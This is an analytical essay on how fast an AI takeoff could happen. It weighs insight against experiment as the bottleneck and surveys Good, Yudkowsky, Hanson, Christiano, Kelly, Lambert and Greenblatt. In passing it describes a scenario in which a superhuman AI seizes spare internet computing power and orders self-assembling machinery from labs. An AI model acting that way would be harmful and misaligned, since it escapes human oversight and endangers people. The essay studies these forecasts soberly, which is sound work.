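# Insight or Experiment: What a Fast AI Takeoff Would Need, and How to Forecast It

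## What the dispute is about

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether that period would last days or decades. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI system that became the world's best AI researcher would mostly need to think, or mostly need to run tests and wait for the results. A system that thinks thousands of times faster than people could get through years of research in days if the work were mostly thinking. But if the work were mostly testing, its speed of thought would matter much less, because it would spend most of its time waiting for computers to finish their runs.

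The case is still hypothetical. In a 2026 paper for the research institute RAND, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that AI systems already automate significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Most of the dispute is about how rapidly this would happen. A fast takeoff would take between days and about a year, and a slow one several years or decades, though authors draw the line in different places.

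### Good's argument

The idea of runaway improvement in AI goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to build one with that of a baby. For a little more money, they would build a "baby Newton". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to advance far faster after that than it ever had.

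Three years later, Good (1965) put the argument in the form that people still quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He also thought the explosion could come soon after human-level AI, because if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

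This loop is now called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the methods which produce the next, better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the explosion may not follow if improvements get harder to find, or if some scarce input holds up the loop. To illustrate the first problem with invented numbers, suppose each generation of AI does research 10 percent faster than the one before. If each improvement also takes 20 percent more work than the last, the wait for the next generation grows by about 9 percent each time, and progress slows even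 though the AI keeps improving itself. If each improvement takes only 5 percent more work, the wait shrinks by about 5 percent each time, and progress speeds up. Good's three steps don't establish which of these cases applies.

They also leave out testing. This is odd, because elsewhere in the same paper Good gave testing a clear role. He expected designers to find the right parameters for the first machine by "speculation, theory, and experiment", with the share of speculation highest at the start, and he warned that the experiments needed to check his own theory of the brain would be laborious and expensive. About the machines that would come later he wrote only that ultraintelligent machines would design them, and that he was in no position to guess on what principles. Would those designers still need laborious and expensive experiments? An editor of the 1962 volume had already raised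 a doubt of this kind in a note to Good's essay: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time over them. (The editor's example was psychical research, which has not aged well.)

### Insight, and three kinds of experiment

People disagree about whether insight or accumulated experiment would be in short supply once AI made thinking fast and plentiful. An insight here is a new general idea about how to build a mind, reached mainly by reasoning. Accumulated experiment is the knowledge that comes only from running many tests. Real research mixes the two, because a failed test can suggest an idea, which researchers then use to choose the next test.

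"Experiment" also covers several activities that run at very different speeds, and an argument that is sound for one can fail for another.

Most experiments in AI research are computational and involve training or altering a model and measuring the result. Some are quick, such as timing a model to see whether new code makes it run faster. Others are slow. Cunningham and colleagues count new architectures (the basic layout of a neural network) among the improvements that are costly to verify, since an idea that works in a small model may not work in a large one. The extreme case is a full training run. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI's final run for GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high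 ones gives about $1.2 billion. The true uncertainty is narrower, since the low values are unlikely to hold all at once, but either way the run is too expensive to repeat routinely. Faster thinking would not shorten such a run, but it might let a researcher learn the same thing from a much smaller one. Whether it could is one of the main points on which the two sides differ.

Physical laboratory work does not necessarily speed up when thinking does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the best-known advocate of the fast view, once asked how long the next generation of computer chips would take if the minds designing it ran a million times faster than ours. A year and a half of pure thought would then take about 47 seconds. But chip makers also have to make and test the chips, and Scott Alexander, who discusses the example in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, grants that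 at such speeds inputs other than thinking would dominate. This matters much more for a takeoff that depends on better hardware than for one that comes from better software on existing chips.

The slowest kind of experiment is often real-world use, through which customers learn what a product is good for and what is wrong with it. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent, gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. In a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson observed that these tools did not make the team radically productive. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate among many builders and users. The need for permission can also delay adoption, as it does with self-driving cars.

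It is less clear that an AI must go through all this to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. Hanson's point about tools could therefore be right about the economy, and a fast takeoff could still happen inside a laboratory. His point would count against that takeoff only if AI research itself depends on lessons from outside users.

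### What the computing power is for

The standard measure of progress in AI software is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability. If a new method reaches that level with half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, better algorithms made it possible to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text with about 700 times less training compute, an improvement of roughly 2.5 times a year. A gain in efficiency counts the same whether it came from one clever idea or a thousand small adjustments.

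AI companies use computing power ("compute", in the field's shorthand) in three main ways:

- The final training run produces the model that the company releases.
- Experiments test ideas before that run, at many scales. The computing power that goes into them is experimental compute.
- Inference is the running of finished models. Most people meet it as a chatbot answering a question, but an AI system that does research also runs on inference.

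The familiar picture of AI development includes only the first and last of these. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies using press reports, stock-market filings and their own estimates of what each final run cost.

| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
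|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

On top of its $5 billion, Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference.

The remainder pays for experiments, but also for generating artificial training data and for training models that the companies never release. The percentages measure spending rather than computation, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time than final runs do. Even so, all three companies, despite great differences in size and business model, spent more than three quarters of this budget on something other than the final run.

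That is evidence that experiment matters in research as people do it now. Companies with human researchers find it worthwhile to buy a great deal of testing, but a much better researcher might need less. Denain and Wu mention that a competitor who learned which ideas work could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost, so much of the money buys knowledge of which ideas work. If an AI could get some of that knowledge by reasoning, it would save the corresponding share of the cost, but we can't tell from these accounts how large that share is.

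### Two questions that people run together

So far the question has been what an AI needs in order to improve. A second question is how to forecast that improvement, whether by trusting an argument about how intelligence works or by waiting for measurements and extending the trend. The two questions are easy to confuse because the words "theory" and "evidence" come up in both, but their answers are independent. Someone could conclude entirely from an economic model that AI progress depends on slow experiments, or conclude from what they have seen AI do that it will improve rapidly by thinking.

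Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, comes close to the second position. In a passage that Noah Smith quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Patel likens AI research to the kind of mathematics at which current systems do unusually well, where persistence turns up many results that were already within reach. Mathematics relies on thought alone about as much as any science can, so on the first question he leans toward thinking, though not entirely, since persistence in AI research can mean running many tests. On the second question he relies on observation. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. After three months of debating the question and watching AI progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, he moved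 his estimate to 2030 at the latest.

Good's forecasts show why the questions should be kept separate. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the century. Both dates were wrong. These errors are some evidence against forecasting dates by reasoning, but they don't test his claim about what such a machine could do once built.

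### The argument from 2008 to 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky set out the two positions in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the industrial revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to take between a few hours and a few years. He called this fast takeoff inside a single AI project "foom". They debated in person in 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky restated his position in a technical report about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

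Hanson and Yudkowsky had not changed each other's minds much by the time Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took up the gradualist side. Christiano revived and extended some of Hanson's arguments in 2018, and he and Yudkowsky debated them at the end of 2021. He gave a testable definition of a "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that output now doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of nearly 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years would require about 19 percent a year. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be faster than anything in economic history, and Christiano gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

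Since then economists have tried to express the dispute in measurable quantities. Much of this work concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better software on a fixed stock of hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered two possible obstacles, the computing power needed to discover better algorithms and the time needed to train each new system. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimated that the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself but getting stronger. A month later Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found an explosion in 49 percent of his simulations.

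Models like these need figures from inside the AI companies, which are hard to get. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. But Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

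## The case that a few insights would be enough

Yudkowsky argued that one general idea about how minds work could make an enormous number of later problems easier to solve, and that an AI could use each such idea to get better at finding the next. His main evidence that the gains would be large is that human brains came to outperform chimpanzee brains quickly by evolutionary standards.

### What an insight does to a search

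Solving a hard problem means searching through many possible answers, most of them bad. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky defined an insight as a piece of knowledge that reduces the work needed to solve a whole range of problems. His main example is calculus, which people can apply to a new problem without starting the search over.

To show the alternative, he imagined creatures that evolve arithmetic one special case at a time. They first learn to add five to things, then to add six to odd numbers, and so on, until they have so many special cases that general addition would no longer help them survive. They would need 10,000 separate answers to add any two numbers below 100 this way. A child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and how to carry can add numbers of any length.

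Yudkowsky expected insights to come in large pieces because human thought differs from natural selection. Natural selection works on small changes to existing genes, so gains build up gradually, whereas people can work out why an idea succeeds and apply that reason in very different areas. He allowed that evolution sometimes did something similar. For example, the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins than it was making when it first evolved, which made many later adaptations easier. In AI, he expected programmers with an insight into intelligence to pull suddenly ahead of those without it. He expected another jump once AI systems could do AI theory themselves.

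Calculus shows that some insights are large, but not that researchers have any large ones about intelligence left to find. A commenter under Yudkowsky's next post, *Recursion, Magic*, asked what evidence he had that insight applied to building minds. Hanson thought the key issue was how "chunky" and powerful the undiscovered insights into thinking are, as he wrote after their live debate in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011).

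Yudkowsky offered six reasons to think that powerful insights remain. One is that people who do well on some mental tasks tend to do well on others, which might mean that some brains have more of a single general advantage. Another is that the invention of science allowed progress in many different fields. Hanson answered that the link between abilities could come from brain chemistry, or from clever people having children together. He argued that science needed a large enough community of people in contact with each other, and no change in anybody's brain. Both of Hanson's explanations are plausible, so the case for powerful insights depends mostly on the comparison with chimpanzees.

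### When the improved mind does the improving

Human insights don't change the design of the human brain. Repeating an insight doesn't add to it either. Yudkowsky accepted this, since nobody can go through Newton's steps again and get a calculus twice as powerful. But an AI with a new insight into intelligence could use it to rebuild itself, and then look for the next insight with a better mind.

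*Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of the 2008 posts, compares this to reinvesting interest. Its example is a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. Someone who spends the interest collects $25,000 over 50 years and still has the $10,000 bond. Someone who could reinvest the interest at the same rate would end up with about $115,000. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote the difference as two equations. If constant effort comes from outside, ability y grows in proportion to time t, so y = mt. If ability drives its own growth, then dy/dt = my, and ability grows exponentially, as y = e^(mt). In both equations, m is the strength of the effect.

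An AI's self-improvement will die out unless each improvement leads, on average, to at least one more. Yudkowsky borrowed a measure for this from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of further atoms that split because one atom has split. For a self-improving AI, it would be the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. Suppose an AI begins with 100 improvements:

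| Round | New improvements if k = 0.9 | New improvements if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 39 | 236 |
| 25 | 8 | 985 |
| 50 | fewer than 1 | 10,672 |

If k is 0.9, the AI makes about 1,000 improvements in total and then stops. If k is 1.1, it makes more than 100,000 in the first 50 rounds and is still speeding up.

*Recursion, Magic* works through a case in which k is far below 1. An optimizing compiler translates other programs into machine instructions and makes them run faster, and engineers can run it on itself. Suppose that this makes it 20 percent faster, and that the extra speed gives it time to find a few more shortcuts on the next pass. On simple assumptions, each round adds only a fifth as much as the one before, so the total gain rises to 24 percent, then 24.8 percent, and never passes 25 percent.

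The post also discusses Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. Eurisko worked by rules of thumb, and it could revise those rules, including the ones it used for making revisions. It became champion at the war game Traveller without ever having played a human opponent. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight, since Eurisko made its changes either blindly or by simple procedures.

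Hanson pointed out that Lenat had drawn a different lesson, that Eurisko didn't know enough. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge store of hand-entered knowledge. In a 1998 thread on the Extropians mailing list, one participant had already replied to this argument that Lenat won with one big insight and then failed with many small ones. Cyc does seem to have disappointed, but Hanson suggested that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. A single stalled program is weak evidence for either theory.

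### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concluded that self-improving AI should show a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern, either stalling without outside help or entering a fast intelligence explosion. He accepted that some systems would fall in between and make slow, steady progress, but thought this middle range could be narrow and that any system in it would be moving toward the fast side. An AI would improve itself at a pace people could comfortably follow only if its returns diminished at just the right rate, and he saw no reason to expect that.

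A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that the equation contains no such border. The number m can take any value, and an economy that grows by 3 percent a year follows the same equation as an AI that doubles its ability every hour. Yudkowsky had given a kind of answer in the comments when the post first appeared. He wrote that the range of possible speeds is enormous and the human timescale is a small "keyhole" within it, so a self-improving AI is unlikely to end up there. Another commenter replied that AI development starts on the human timescale, because people do all the early work, possibly for many years.

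That reply seems right. An AI that takes over research bit by bit would pass through the human range on its way up, so its starting speed isn't a random draw from all possible speeds. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger, which fits an industry in this position. How long the passage would take remains open, and what happens afterward could still be very fast.

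A contributor to the 2013 discussion *Why AI may not foom* objected that programmers get less and less from polishing a program, and that no general method exists for finding the most efficient program for a given problem. Yudkowsky agreed that code changes would eventually hit a ceiling, but he thought it was far above the human level. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and people do science with brains that evolved for different work. He knew of no reason why improving minds should suddenly become much harder just past the human level.

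How long each round takes matters as much as k does. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without them, Yudkowsky notes, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast. (He adds that he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.)

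His scenario for AI therefore relies on quick rounds of improvement. The AI makes large gains through better computer science, on computers it already has or can rent, without waiting for new chip factories. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns a tenth of a percent every hour. If the returns are reinvested, the second grows about 6,300-fold over the year. But if the AI had to check each of those small gains with a week-long test, and could run only one test at a time, a year of gains would come to about 5 percent. Whether small improvements add up to an explosion therefore depends on how long they take to test.

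### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main evidence for expecting k to be above 1 for an AI, when it was below 1 for Eurisko, comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the process that produced them hardly changed over the relevant period. Genes mutated and recombined, and natural selection favored the ones that helped, without any foresight. Yet humans can do things far beyond chimpanzees' abilities, such as landing on the Moon.

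Yudkowsky writes that the difference in brain size alone "tells us very little", because most of the difference between the species is probably in how the brain works. He relies more on how quickly intelligence evolved. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, the later steps should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. He admits that this is hard to quantify, since nobody knows how much cleverer each species was than the one before.

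A second argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total in humans. Our ancestors' brains grew as their wiring improved. If better wiring had let a smaller brain do the same work, and extra thinking had been of little use, their brains should have shrunk instead. Yudkowsky infers that better wiring made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

His third argument comes from the arithmetic of natural selection. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the size of the population. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 percent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to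 nearly 9,000 generations. So if improvements to the brain had quickly become less useful, evolution should have slowed almost to a halt.

However, small gains in intelligence may have brought outsized rewards in the competition for mates, and those rewards would be weak evidence of how useful such gains would be to an AI. Selection for intelligence also probably got stronger over time, which would hide some decline in the returns. Yudkowsky concedes both points and claims only that the evolutionary record is hard to reconcile with sharply falling returns.

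He then notes that natural selection never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to design what came next, while an AI could use each improvement immediately to search for another. If blind selection at a steady pace produced such large gains, he reasoned, a designer that got smarter as it worked should produce them much faster.

Hanson replied that the human advantage came from accumulating culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but he argued that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of the traits that support it. Language let humans pass on ideas more precisely, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for those ideas. Once they crossed the threshold, knowledge piled up over generations, and chimpanzees couldn't copy enough of it to catch up. Hanson also noted that whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately let them support a larger population.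 Instead, it made their capacity to do so grow faster, as one would expect if the change had helped people spread innovations. On this account, a modest change in the brain had a very large effect because it took humans past the threshold, and an AI that already has access to all of human culture couldn't cross the same threshold again.

Yudkowsky grants that speech and writing made a real difference. But he argues that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that such gains have kept coming anyway. The printing press arrived long after speech and writing, and its effects seem to have been larger. He is also "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds are behind us. People still have to pass on knowledge slowly, through words and years of schooling, while an AI could copy an entire skill. And he doubts that sharing knowledge explains everything,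 since chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

To show how badly human minds combine, Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky admitted in a later note that Kasparov had apparently been reading his opponents' online discussions during the game, which makes the game weaker evidence.

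Hanson is right that we can't infer the value of a better brain design from the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because culture could account for almost any share of that gap. Yudkowsky shows in his answer that large gains may still lie ahead, but he concedes that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. Some of the gains he has in mind, such as copying skills, come simply from being software. Hanson doesn't count those as insights, since every competing AI team would have them. That matters for Hanson's question of whether one team could overtake the world, but less for how fast AI as a whole would improve.

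### What is left for experiments

Another weakness of the evolutionary evidence is that natural selection works only by trial and error, without insight. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms lived and died before humans appeared. The record suggests that minds can improve a great deal through such testing without a steep rise in difficulty, but it can't show that reasoning would produce the same improvement.

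Yudkowsky compares evolution with human engineers. Engineers can think through a whole design and fix problems before they build anything, so they easily reach designs that evolution almost never does, such as the freely rotating wheel. They have also had only a tiny fraction of the time that evolution has had. He concludes that intelligence can replace a great many trials.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report argues that an AI could trade insight against experiment. Evolution ran a vast number of trials with no intelligence behind them, while human AI researchers have run far fewer with much more thought. An AI might start an intelligence explosion if it were cleverer than evolution and tried more designs than human researchers can. Yudkowsky's best guess was that the AI would need to be much better than an improved compiler, but could be far less capable than many sped-up copies of the mathematician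 John von Neumann, his example of extreme human ability. He was very uncertain about this, and he put the chance that the next such AI would set off an explosion at much less than 50 percent.

Yudkowsky argues that people learn only a small part of what they could from the data they already have, a point he also makes in his story "That Alien Message". A better mind would therefore, in his view, need far fewer new observations. He accepts that an AI would still need to run some experiments, and that slow instruments might delay it for a time.

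Some readers thought Yudkowsky was still underrating experiments. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* wrote that an AI with internet access would get only the knowledge that people already had. It could form many hypotheses from that knowledge, but it would have to test them, the commenter argued, citing the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky probably thought an AI would need some observations, but far fewer than people assume.

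This is a reasonable defense, but "far fewer" is imprecise. An AI that needed a tenth as many experiments as people do would still spend much of its time waiting for results, while one that needed a millionth as many would spend very little. The arguments from evolution and calculus don't establish which is closer to the truth.

### The view since 2025

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might come to work like the human brain, defended a version of the fast view in a pair of 2025 posts called "Foom & Doom". He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core algorithm, which the human brain uses in some form and which AI researchers haven't yet found. He thinks that once they had a system based on it that could do anything impressive, they would need very little further research to reach superintelligence. He guesses between zero and 30 person-years, which a small team could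 finish in a few years at most. He reasons that people taught themselves farming, mathematics and spaceflight with much the same brain, so the power must lie mainly in how the brain learns.

The obvious objection is that AI has not developed this way. Today's language models improved through larger training runs, more data and a long series of technical adjustments. Byrnes largely agrees about language models, but he expects the fast takeoff to come from a different kind of AI, so their history is weak evidence against him. However, this makes his claim hard to test until someone builds such a system. Hanson's point about culture also applies, because people with the same brains needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge before they could build a rocket. And Byrnes's estimate covers only the research that remains after the core algorithm starts to work, while finding that algorithm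 could still take a great many experiments.

Yudkowsky has partly moved away from his 2008 view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, emphasize that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody understands in detail how the result works. The book's main claim, that a superhuman AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a takeoff within days.

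An AI grown in this way might not be able to improve itself, a problem that a reader of *Hard Takeoff* raised in 2008. He expected a working AI's code to be small and already well optimized, and its mind to consist of a vast number of learned connections. The AI could then gain little by rewriting its code, and its network might be too complicated for it to understand. Another commenter replied that this makes no difference, because the argument requires only that an AI can write a better AI, whether or not it calls the result "self".

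The reply is right that today's AI systems could, in principle, help build better ones without understanding themselves. But someone still has to train a new system before anyone can tell whether it is better.

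## The case that progress needs accumulated experiment

People who think testing sets the pace of progress have different kinds of testing in mind. Hanson meant the many small improvements that build up across an economy. The writer Kevin Kelly meant laboratory science, where cells grow at their own speed no matter who is studying them. More recently, people who build and study AI systems have argued that learning what improves a model and what the model is good for takes a lot of trial and error.

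### Many small improvements

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson gave five reasons to think that powerful new ideas about the architecture of minds are rare, two of them from economic history. Research on innovation, he writes, finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. Ideas with a wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ideas to support them. Intelligence covers practically every mental task, so an idea that improved all of it at once would have about the widest scope possible. He adds that innovations generally come from a diverse crowd of users and builders, which would put a project working alone at a disadvantage.

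Hanson's other historical reason extends his point about the first humans to farming and industry, which also brought faster population growth rather than an immediate jump in population. He takes this as a sign that all three changes came from better ways of spreading innovations, so any new brain design would have helped mostly with spreading them.

Hanson's remaining three reasons concern AI itself. He said that older AI researchers saw most proposals for new architectures as rearrangements of old ones. Lenat had learned from Eurisko that the more content a mind has, meaning the particular things it knows, the faster it can learn. And most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale. One example was Watson, the IBM system that had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* earlier that year by combining many small contributions.

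The historical reasons rest on far more cases, but the innovating mind did not get better in any of them. The reasons from AI bear more directly on the question, though there is less evidence for them. One rests on informal talk among practitioners, and Cyc's disappointing record counts against another. The point about hardware has held up better. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a lack of suitable hardware helped hold back deep neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

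Language models have made content look more important and easier to get. During training, a model takes in a large share of what people have written, and its owner can then copy the model at almost no cost. So Hanson could be right that ability depends mostly on content, but that content might not take decades to build up.

A reader of Hanson's post raised another difficulty. The first AI to surpass the best human AI researcher might have 10 or 100 times as many insights per week, and that could be a large advantage even if every insight is small. This seems right to me as far as the speed of progress goes.

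Small improvements come slowly only if something other than thinking delays them, such as the need for many different users. The size of the insights matters more for Hanson's question of whether one team could overtake the world than for the speed of progress.

A new architecture would cast serious doubt on Hanson's view if it made models much better at most mental tasks, using the same data and computing power, without years of smaller improvements to support it. His claim about users needs a separate test. If AI systems inside one company kept finding useful improvements at many times the human rate without outside help, AI research wouldn't need the diverse crowd he describes.

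### Experiments that take calendar time

Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, published *Thinkism* in late 2008. He predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman AI appeared. He was attacking a scenario in which a newly superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later. It then emails orders to laboratories, and within two days a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced machines.

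Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the idea that clever enough thinking can solve a problem by itself. He argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how cells age from the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Getting those data requires experiments, and most experiments on living things take days, months or years. He thought physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. In his view, simulations don't remove the problem, because researchers have to check them against the real thing, which runs at its own speed. Kelly did expect AI to speed up science and to generate questions that no human would ask.

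*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, separates how much data a conclusion requires from how quickly anyone can collect it. On the first point, it gives examples of ideas that people could have had much sooner. Ancient civilizations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Lenses were widespread by 1280, but nobody used them to discover cells until 1665. It also cites a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon from a 42-pixel portrait.

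These examples show that people can overlook an idea for centuries, but they don't show that thinking could have replaced the testing. People discovered cells by building a microscope and looking, not by deducing them from the properties of lenses. The participants who recognized Napoleon had already seen pictures of him, so they drew on much more data than 42 pixels.

The reply is stronger on the second point. Researchers can make experiments faster or smaller, run many at once, and choose them better. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a liter of each. It also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within about six years. Its guess is that innovation ran three to four times faster than before the war. That speed-up came partly from spending far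 more on research, so it is evidence that money and people can accelerate experiments, but not that thinking can replace them.

Experiments can run at the same time only if none of them depends on another's results. Suppose a cure requires 1,000 experiments that take a week each. If they are all independent, a large enough laboratory can finish in a week. If they come in 50 rounds, and researchers design each round from the results of the last, the work takes 50 weeks however large the laboratory is. A smarter researcher might need only 10 rounds. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand, but it gives no evidence for that ratio.

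A reader of Kelly's essay brought up "digital twins", detailed computer models of real systems, and wrote that experimenting on a good enough model is a kind of thinking. *Think Twice* takes a similar view. It accepts that people will need physical tests to verify a model, but expects an AI to run the verified parts millions of times faster than reality. Kelly's objection still applies to the unverified parts, which in biology are the majority.

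Slow experiments with cells and colliders, like delays in making chips, have little bearing on a takeoff driven by software. They matter more for how soon a superhuman AI could cure diseases or build new kinds of machines.

The clearest evidence against Kelly's view would be an AI that used already published results to design a fusion reactor or a treatment for aging that worked in its first physical test. A steep drop in the number of rounds of experiments that go into each new drug would be weaker evidence.

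### Messy research inside AI companies

In *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert (2025) applied the case for experiment to AI research itself. Lambert, who helped develop the Tülu 3 language models, was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems make AI research many times faster within a few years.

Lambert argued that speed-ups of that size would be possible only if research were held up solely by the difficulty of using computing power efficiently and writing code. In his experience, researchers spend much of their time exploring data and developing intuitions, then launch large training runs on a hunch. His team found, for example, that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also made Tülu 3 better at mathematics and reasoning. He called this a "lucky find", not something they could have reached by steadily improving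 a score.

Lambert thought AI was becoming good at a different kind of work, rapid trial and error toward a narrow target. Such work makes a model somewhat better, but he doubted it would lead anyone to attempt something like GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which was much larger than its predecessors. He also doubted that companies short of computing power would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of it.

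Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thinks a rapid software intelligence explosion is likely. He replied that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In that forecast, AI that fully automates coding makes research only about 5 times faster, and Greenblatt's own guess is 3. The 25-fold speedup comes with AI that matches the best human researchers at everything, including messy data work. *AI 2027* estimates that getting from the first kind of AI to the second would take humans about five years without AI help, and less time with it. Greenblatt estimates 3 to 10 years without AI help.

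He also suggested that an AI might learn research judgment if developers rewarded it for ideas that improve small models, or trained it to predict the results of training runs. As for computing power, he noted that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 each year. If AI researchers could make it fall much faster, they would save their employer more than they cost.

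Greenblatt is right that the weaknesses of AI in 2025 can't refute a forecast about AI that has overcome them. But both of his training methods depend on a large supply of finished experiments, and a hunch is of little use until somebody tests it. His reply therefore shows how AI might learn to do messy research, but not that the research would need fewer experiments. He accepts that companies' reluctance to put all their computing power into research is some evidence that the returns are modest, though he thinks this could change once AI does the work.

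Lambert cited the complaint that AI had absorbed most of human knowledge and discovered nothing, but AI has since made advances in mathematics that impressed Patel. Those advances weaken Lambert's doubts about AI's originality. They don't settle whether AI can make progress without lucky finds, because mathematics needs few experiments.

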